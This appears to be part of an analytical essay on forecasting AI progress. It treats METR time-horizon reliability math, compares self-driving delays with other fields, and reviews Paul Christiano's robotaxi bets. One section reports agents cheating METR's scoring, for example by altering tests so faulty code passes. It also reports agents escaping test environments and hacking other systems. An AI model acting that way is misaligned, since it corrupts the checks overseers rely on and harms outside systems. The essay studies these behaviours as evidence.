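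According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled every four months. This allows a simple test of the reliability argument. Suppose the 50% horizon is *r* times the 80% horizon, and both double every *m* months. The 80% horizon then reaches today's 50% horizon after

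m × log₂ r months

With *r* = 5 and *m* = 4, that is about nine months. The figures below are METR's. tdo (2025) posted the GPT-5 figures on the forum LessWrong, in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | r | Lag if horizons double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6.5 | 11 months |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 10 months |
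| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 | 15 months |

Curve fitting may have produced much of the jump in the last row, which looks like evidence for Karpathy because the agent's reliable work seems to have fallen further behind its best work. METR (2026) explained in March that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. A few of these failures make the curve too flat, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% and 80% horizons would be 9.4 and 2.1 hours, *r* would be 4.5, and the lag would be back to about nine months. METR also corrected a separate fitting mistake in March.

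The lag is fairly robust to errors in the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would probably move the 50% and 80% horizons together and leave *r* about the same. Even if *r* were wrong by a factor of two, the lag would change by only one doubling, or four months.

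Nine months is much shorter than the roughly six years between Karpathy's perfect ride and Waymo opening driverless rides to the public. But an agent that fails one time in five is still far too unreliable to leave alone with serious work, so the 80% horizon is only an early test of the reliability argument.

### Extending the curve to 99%

METR's logistic curve can be extended to stricter standards. If *t* is the length of a task and *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success *p* follows

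ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(H / t)

where *k* is the steepness of the curve. The left side is ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%, and ln 99, or 4.60, at 99%. So the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many doublings behind as the 80% horizon. With *r* = 5, a doubling every four months and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the results are:

| Success rate | Longest task | Months behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 9 |
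| 90% | 75 minutes | 15 |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 31 |
| 99.9% | 19 seconds | 46 |

On METR's logistic curve, each extra nine of reliability adds about ln 10 to the log-odds of success, so each nine takes about the same time, roughly 15 months. That fits Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work. Tesla's cars gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months, so by this estimate agents are gaining nines about 1.3 to 2 times as fast.

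These numbers depend on a part of the curve that nobody has measured, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. By the 3/*F* rule used for road deaths, an agent would have to complete about 300 tasks of the same length without a failure to show 99% reliability at that length. METR has about 230 tasks in total, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Even a perfect agent could not show 99% reliability if one task in a hundred were faulty.

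Small changes in the curve affect the estimated horizon far more at a 99% success rate than at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first estimates imply a 99% horizon of about 9 seconds, while the adjusted ones imply about 4 minutes.

The assumption that every doubling is equally hard is also doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Once an agent reached a 99% horizon of a few minutes, it would be in that range, and its horizon might grow quickly. The table's 31 months could therefore be too long as well as too short.

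METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. This is reasonable, but they can grow at the same rate and still reach a given length years later.

### Success rates on real work

OpenAI's figures for its own staff suggest that the gap may be widening outside METR's tests. Fitting the same curve to its two groups of tasks, and placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives rough horizons for both months:

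| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| r | 4 | 8 |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. If that is right, the lag formula is too optimistic for real work, because it assumes *r* stays constant. But the 80% figures are extrapolated well below the two-hour minimum, so they need support from other evidence.

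In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His numbers imply that the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 at Google. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

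Naam lists three objections to his own comparison. The index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal. If 15% of the jobs researchers give agents can't be done as described, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Researchers probably also give agents harder and vaguer jobs as the agents improve, so a three-hour task in October may not be comparable to one in March.

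These problems make it hard to say how slowly reliability is growing, but they are less likely to explain the whole 33-fold gap. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

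This is the best evidence outside driving for the reliability argument. It also shows how much agents can do before they are reliable, because OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents that succeed less than half the time. The agents Karpathy compared to interns nobody would hire have since become useful, though mostly to people who can judge the quality of the work.

### Work that a computer can't score

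In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the models still trailed people on judgement. When the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

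One likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can do the scoring. It works much less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

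Slow scoring also makes the later nines of reliability hard to reach. A driving company can count its crashes, but a company that uses agents to set its strategy may never find out which decisions were mistakes, so it can't tell whether the agents are 90% or 99.9% reliable. Christiano's answer depends on engineers being able to check their work, so it is weakest for this kind of job.

### Agents that cheat or break out

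An automatic check can also record a false success. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and classified some of its attempts as cheating. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so the larger number means little by itself. But the gap shows that the model often got past the checker in ways METR didn't accept.

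This weakens the arithmetic of repaired mistakes. In the formula, a check catches a fixed share of mistakes whatever the agent does. But an agent that gets round the check, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes, lowers *c* while appearing to succeed. Human programmers cut corners too. Once a company's agents have learned to defeat a check, the company needs a second one that they can't change.

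Driving has no close equivalent to this, because a car can't rewrite the record of its own crash. Agents can also do harm outside the job they were given. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The cheap copying that Patel describes makes such failures more serious, because all 10,000 copies of a company's agent have the same weakness, as Cruise's cars did. The company can stop them all at once, as Cruise did, but only after someone notices that one has failed.

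## What the cases share, and how far a delay in driving should move a forecast

Long-running agents struggle to make rare failures even rarer, as self-driving cars did, but they run in data centres, can practise at little expense and don't have to react to traffic. The other fields also share only some of driving's difficulties.

| Field | Cost of a rare error | Can people check the output before it takes effect? | Cheap repeat attempts? | Training signal | Real-time physical control | Computing at the point of use | Who is liable | Value when partly right |
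|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Death | No | Only in simulation | Many recordings, few recoveries from mistakes | Yes | One onboard computer | The company if driverless, the driver if not | Comfort, little time saved |
| Chat and writing | Usually small | Yes, by reading | Yes | The next word of a vast corpus | No | Data centre | Mostly the user | High |
| Coding | Small before release, large after | Yes, by review and tests | Yes | Existing code and tests | No | Data centre | Whoever releases the code | High |
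| Mathematics | Wasted time | Yes, often by computer | Yes | Written proofs and proof checkers | No | Data centre | Hardly an issue | High |
| Radiology | A missed cancer | Yes, but a doctor must read the scan | Yes, on old scans | Scans with known diagnoses | No | Ordinary computer | Doctors and hospitals | Moderate |
| Household robots | Breakage, sometimes injury | No | No | Few recordings, almost none of touch | Yes | On the robot or over a network | Unsettled | Low if someone has to watch |
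| Long-running agents | Can be very large | Only some steps | Yes, in test environments | Good for code, poor for judgement | No | Data centre | Unsettled | High for users who can judge the work |

AI advanced quickly in chat, coding and mathematics, and slowly in driving and housework. Radiology and long-running agents are mixed cases, because the software can do more than people will let it do unsupervised.

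### Which features go with slow progress

The comparison between driving and mathematics is the most dramatic but the least useful, because they differ in every column and we can't tell which difference mattered. Pairs that have more in common are more informative.

Coding assistants and long-running agents often use the same models in the same data centres. The main difference is that a programmer checks the assistant's work before it takes effect, so assistants were worth paying for while they still made frequent mistakes. Human checking affects how soon people can use a system, but it doesn't explain how fast the underlying models improve.

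Radiology shares driving's problems of proof and liability, but developers can train its software on old scans. That software became good at some tasks years before self-driving cars did, yet widespread use came slowly in both fields. So proof and liability seem to slow deployment more than they slow progress in capability.

Household robots and cars both act in real time among people, and nobody can check a movement before the machine makes it. A robot's usual mistake does much less harm than a car's, yet robots are further behind. If the harm from rare errors were the main obstacle, robots should be ahead. But robots have far fewer recordings to learn from. Waymo's forecasting models had about a thousand times as many hours of driving as Physical Intelligence's household model had of robots tidying homes. Handling objects may also be harder than steering.

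The best comparison is within driving. In Gigaflow's simulator, where crashes do no harm, a tiny network learned to drive in under ten days. It still had to react quickly, so neither the need for quick reactions nor the limits of a small computer can explain why learning on real roads was slow. The comparison is imperfect because the network didn't have to recognise anything in the simulator.

The pairs suggest that capability rose quickly mostly where AI systems could easily make repeated attempts and get a score that engineers could trust. They also suggest that people could use AI early mostly where they could check its work before it took effect. Whether the AI controls something physical separates the fields almost as well, but in this table physical control always comes with unchecked actions and practice that is hard to repeat, so we can't tell from these cases whether it matters by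 itself.

### Why seven cases can't settle it

The table has more columns than rows, so some column was likely to fit by luck. Suppose we call each field simply fast or slow and fill in a column by tossing coins. The column would agree with the record on at least six of the seven rows one time in sixteen. With eight such columns, the chance that at least one does this well is

1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 40%

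The evidence is weaker still because the rows aren't independent. Chat, coding, mathematics and agents all rely on large language models, so a single breakthrough affected all four. It's also easy to find an obstacle in a field once you know its progress was slow. A fairer test would rate new fields now, before anyone knows how they turn out.

Still, the comparison is good enough to rule out a shared method as sufficient for a shared pace, since all seven fields use deep learning but have progressed at different speeds. It also gives forecasters a reason to expect that self-driving cars would have been late even if deep learning was doing well.

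### How much evidence a late car provides

How far a delay should move a forecast depends on how likely the delay was anyway. Imagine a forecaster in 2018 who thinks there is a 30% chance that deep learning is stalling. If it is, cars will almost certainly be late, say with 95% probability. The forecaster also needs the chance that cars would be late if deep learning were fine. If that is 30%, Bayes' rule gives

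0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.285 / 0.495 ≈ 58%

Late cars have then nearly doubled the chance of a stall. But if driving's own obstacles made cars 70% likely to be late in any case, the result is

0.285 / (0.285 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.775 ≈ 37%

This is a rise of only seven points. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds for others:

| Chance of late cars if deep learning is fine | Chance of a stall after cars are late | Chance of a stall if cars had been on time |
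|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 3% |
| 50% | 45% | 4% |
| 70% | 37% | 7% |
| 90% | 31% | 18% |

The last column shows an asymmetry. If driving is very hard for reasons of its own, delays in self-driving are weak evidence that AI progress has stalled, but cars that arrived on time would have been strong evidence that it hadn't. A forecaster can therefore reasonably give more weight to good news from driving than to bad news.

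Later evidence from other fields can easily outweigh a delay in self-driving. Suppose rapid progress in language models had a 5% chance if deep learning was stalling and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Seeing that progress would cut the 58% probability of a stall to 12%, and the 37% to about 5%. Anyone who still cited self-driving delays after 2023 as proof of a general stall was leaving out stronger evidence.

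A delay in driving should count for more in a field that resembles driving. Suppose we give a 50% chance to the narrower hypothesis that machines acting physically among people need a decade or more to get from a convincing demonstration to unattended use. If the delay in self-driving cars was 90% likely under that hypothesis and 40% likely otherwise, it raises the hypothesis's probability to 69%. That should matter to someone forecasting household robots, but it has no bearing on a forecast about theorem proving.

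### Counting one delay several times

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of many steps, it is easy to count the same evidence more than once. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It gives probabilities for ten things that all have to happen, including 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for finding a way for the AI to learn faster than people, and 16% for getting the running cost low enough. The product of all ten is 0.4%.

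A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the paper's use of self-driving. The paper cited the difficulty of self-driving as evidence that the algorithms weren't good enough, but it also estimated that cars had far too little computing power to learn to drive, even with human-level algorithms. Either problem would explain the delay, so the commenter asked how it could also be evidence of a separate obstacle, slow learning.

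The objection is right as a matter of probability. Suppose there are three possible obstacles, each with an independent 30% chance of being real. Any one of them makes cars 95% likely to be late, and without any of them the chance is 30%. A forecaster who considers the obstacles one at a time, and forgets the other two, raises each from 30% to 58%, as in the first calculation above. The right figure is

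0.30 × 0.95 / (0.657 × 0.95 + 0.343 × 0.30) = 0.285 / 0.727 ≈ 39%

Here 0.657 is the chance that at least one obstacle is real, and 0.343 is the chance that none is. The forecaster who counts the delay three times ends up with an 8% chance that no obstacle is real, when it should be 14%. If one of the obstacles then turns out to be real, the chance of each of the other two should go back to 30%, because that obstacle already explains the delay.

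Multiplying the factors together makes this error larger. If a delay justifies cutting only one factor by a third, but a forecaster cuts three factors by a third, the product falls to 30% of its original value instead of 67%.

The paper's defence is that its probabilities are conditional, so the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Assuming that somebody invents good algorithms by 2043 doesn't mean that cars had them in 2018. Poor algorithms could still explain the whole delay, in which case the delay would add little evidence for slow learning.

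Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the paper, gave a better answer on learning. He pointed out that AlphaZero could learn quickly because a computer can simulate a board game exactly and calculate the score with very little computation. Driving simulators are imperfect, so companies have to send out fleets, and judging what a car did usually takes human supervision. These limits concern how cars learn rather than when they arrived, so they can count as separate evidence. He concluded that the chance of fast learning on every task must be below 100%, since some other tasks, such as teaching people to swim, will also have slow and expensive feedback. That is a good reason to include the step, but it doesn't justify an estimate as low as 40%.

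The commenter pressed harder on computing power. The paper estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and it implied a less than 15% chance that anyone could match the brain with 10¹⁷ operations a second by 2043. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, it would need 10¹⁶ even in that optimistic case, and self-driving cars of the time had about 10¹⁴. Someone who believed the paper should therefore have been amazed if cars could drive at all, and should have learned nothing from their failure.

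Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate. He guessed that driving takes 1% of the brain, and widened the range for early, inefficient systems to between 10¹⁴ and 10²³. Cars at the time were at the very bottom of that range, which he found surprising but not stunning. He admitted that this reasoning was "motivated". He also argued that cars still drove much worse than people, for example on unmapped roads, in heavy snow, or when a firefighter waves traffic past a burning car.

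Waymo has since very probably passed the average human driver within its service areas, using computers that fit in a car. Either the paper's estimate of the computing needed to do a brain's work was too high, or driving on mapped city streets uses much less than 1% of a brain. Sanders had allowed for the second possibility, suggesting that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain and robust driving 10%, a range so wide that cars can hardly test the estimate.

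He was much clearer about what would change his mind by 2030:

| State of self-driving | Effect on his AGI forecast |
|---|---|
| Robotaxis still struggle with crowded car parks and rare situations | Less likely |
| Robotaxis are common across the US, but rare elsewhere, and few people own a self-driving car | No change |
| Cars are superhuman on many measures of driving, beyond crash rates | More likely |
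| Cars quickly learn new places with new signs and rules, and spread across all countries | Much more likely |

Self-driving is currently somewhere around the second row, with signs of the fourth. In 2023 Sanders didn't expect a Waymo car to cope well with a new city. In *Ready to Ride* (2026), Waymo announced its first launch in several cities at once, with four opening on the same day, and plans for more than 20. It has also announced that it is going to London, Munich and Singapore, where the signs and rules are different. But it still maps each place and tests there before opening, so its cars don't yet learn a new city the way a visiting driver does.

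### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made similar bets about a dozen times. That April he thought the chance was 60%, but by 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%. By July 2023 the only clear case was Waymo in Phoenix, so he lost.

The dozen lost bets all depended on one event, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Suppose Christiano gave the event a 60% chance and a sceptic gave it 30%. The event did not happen, an outcome 1.75 times as likely on the sceptic's view (70% against 40%), so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the sceptic 64% to 36%. Treating the bets as twelve independent events would give odds of more than 800 to one in the sceptic's favour.

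In the discussion that followed, he said he would make the same bet again for July 2028. His median estimate was "probably 2.5 years" until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, which meant about January 2026. He had changed the estimate from two years within a minute of posting, and told readers to judge the forecast's stability by that change.

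Waymo reached ten cities close to that date, but the exact month depends on how we count. On 24 February 2026 it began service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported that this brought it to ten metropolitan markets, while Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were still testing in only a few cities. The other six were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin, according to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026).

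But Orlando is the country's 58th-largest city, so only nine cities counted toward Christiano's condition at that point. The tenth was Nashville, where Waymo (2026) admitted its first public riders in April. Waymo's zones around San Francisco and Phoenix also include parts of San Jose and Mesa, which are in the top 50, and counting those separately would make the date February instead.

The new services were also by invitation at first. In 2023 a commenter had argued that San Francisco shouldn't count, because riders had to join a waiting list. On that stricter view a city counts only once anyone can download the app and get a ride:

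| 2026 | What changed | Top-50 cities with public riders | Top-50 cities open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Dallas, Houston and San Antonio start by invitation | 9 | 5 |
| April | Nashville starts by invitation, Miami opens to anyone | 10 | 6 |
| 25 June | Nashville opens to anyone | 10 | 7 |
| 4 August | Dallas opens to anyone | 10 | 8 |
| 20 August | Houston opens to anyone | 10 | 9 |
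| Early September | Denver, San Diego and Tampa start by invitation | 13 | 9 |
| 14 October | San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa open to anyone | 13 | 12 |

The ten cities came roughly three months after Christiano's median on the loose count and roughly nine months after it on the strict one. Either way, a bet on July 2028 would already have won. The first bet also looks less foolish, since ten cities took about ten years instead of the seven and a quarter he had allowed.

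Some of the original bets had a harder condition, that the cars could cover more than half of the commutes in each city, allowing for bad weather and for homes and offices outside the zone. His median for this was 3.5 years, or about January 2027, which looks too early. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) gave the size of the first zones in Texas as 25 to 60 square miles, while Houston covers 640 square miles and San Antonio nearly 500. Commutes are concentrated near the centre, and Waymo has enlarged many of its zones since, but it probably doesn't cover half the commutes in ten large cities yet.

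### The lessons Christiano drew and rejected

Christiano disagreed that expectations for self-driving had been wildly optimistic. Most people he asked in 2016, including people in the technology industry, thought even 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He traced the impression of optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. His explanation leaves out the launch dates promised by General Motors, Ford and nuTonomy, though a company's launch date is a target and often an advertisement, so it can be far more optimistic than what its engineers expect.

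The difference matters for how surprising the delay was. Looking back, Christiano thought he should have given ten cities by 2023 a chance of 30% to 40%, and he considered 10% as unreasonable as 60%. That makes lateness 60% to 70% likely overall. With the same 30% prior on a stall, and the same 95% chance of late cars if there was one, the chance of a stall after the delay would be

0.285 / 0.70 ≈ 41%, or 0.285 / 0.60 ≈ 48%

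This increase is real, but much smaller than the one the commentators made in 2018, when they judged AI as a whole by driving.

He also rejected the reliability argument for most other jobs, and the idea that driving is an easy problem for AI. He did accept that he had underestimated how far a good demonstration is from a dependable product, and he decided to trust sceptical expert opinion somewhat more, because it reflects obstacles that experts know about but can't easily describe. But he insisted that both lessons were modest, since a person who calls something an even bet should expect to be wrong half the time. He believed his other AI forecasts over the same seven years had missed about equally often in both directions.

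Another commenter drew the lesson that engineers solve what everyone took to be the main obstacle, then find many smaller ones between that solution and a product. He expected AI assistants to arrive long before systems that could replace a worker outright, which is what happened in coding.

Christiano then applied this to transformative AI, by which he meant systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He gave it about a 30% chance by July 2033, close to the odds that, in hindsight, he would have given the cars. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about self-driving and thousands of hours thinking about advanced AI. People who worked on cars thought 30% was too high for cars, while the AI researchers he most respected thought it was too low for transformative AI.

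A reader doubted that the extra hours helped, since more work on a flawed model doesn't correct it. The disagreement among experts is better evidence, although people who choose to work on advanced AI may be inclined to expect it soon. Christiano said that the slow arrival of driverless cars, and of much else in his lifetime, had lowered his forecast for AI, but not below 30%.
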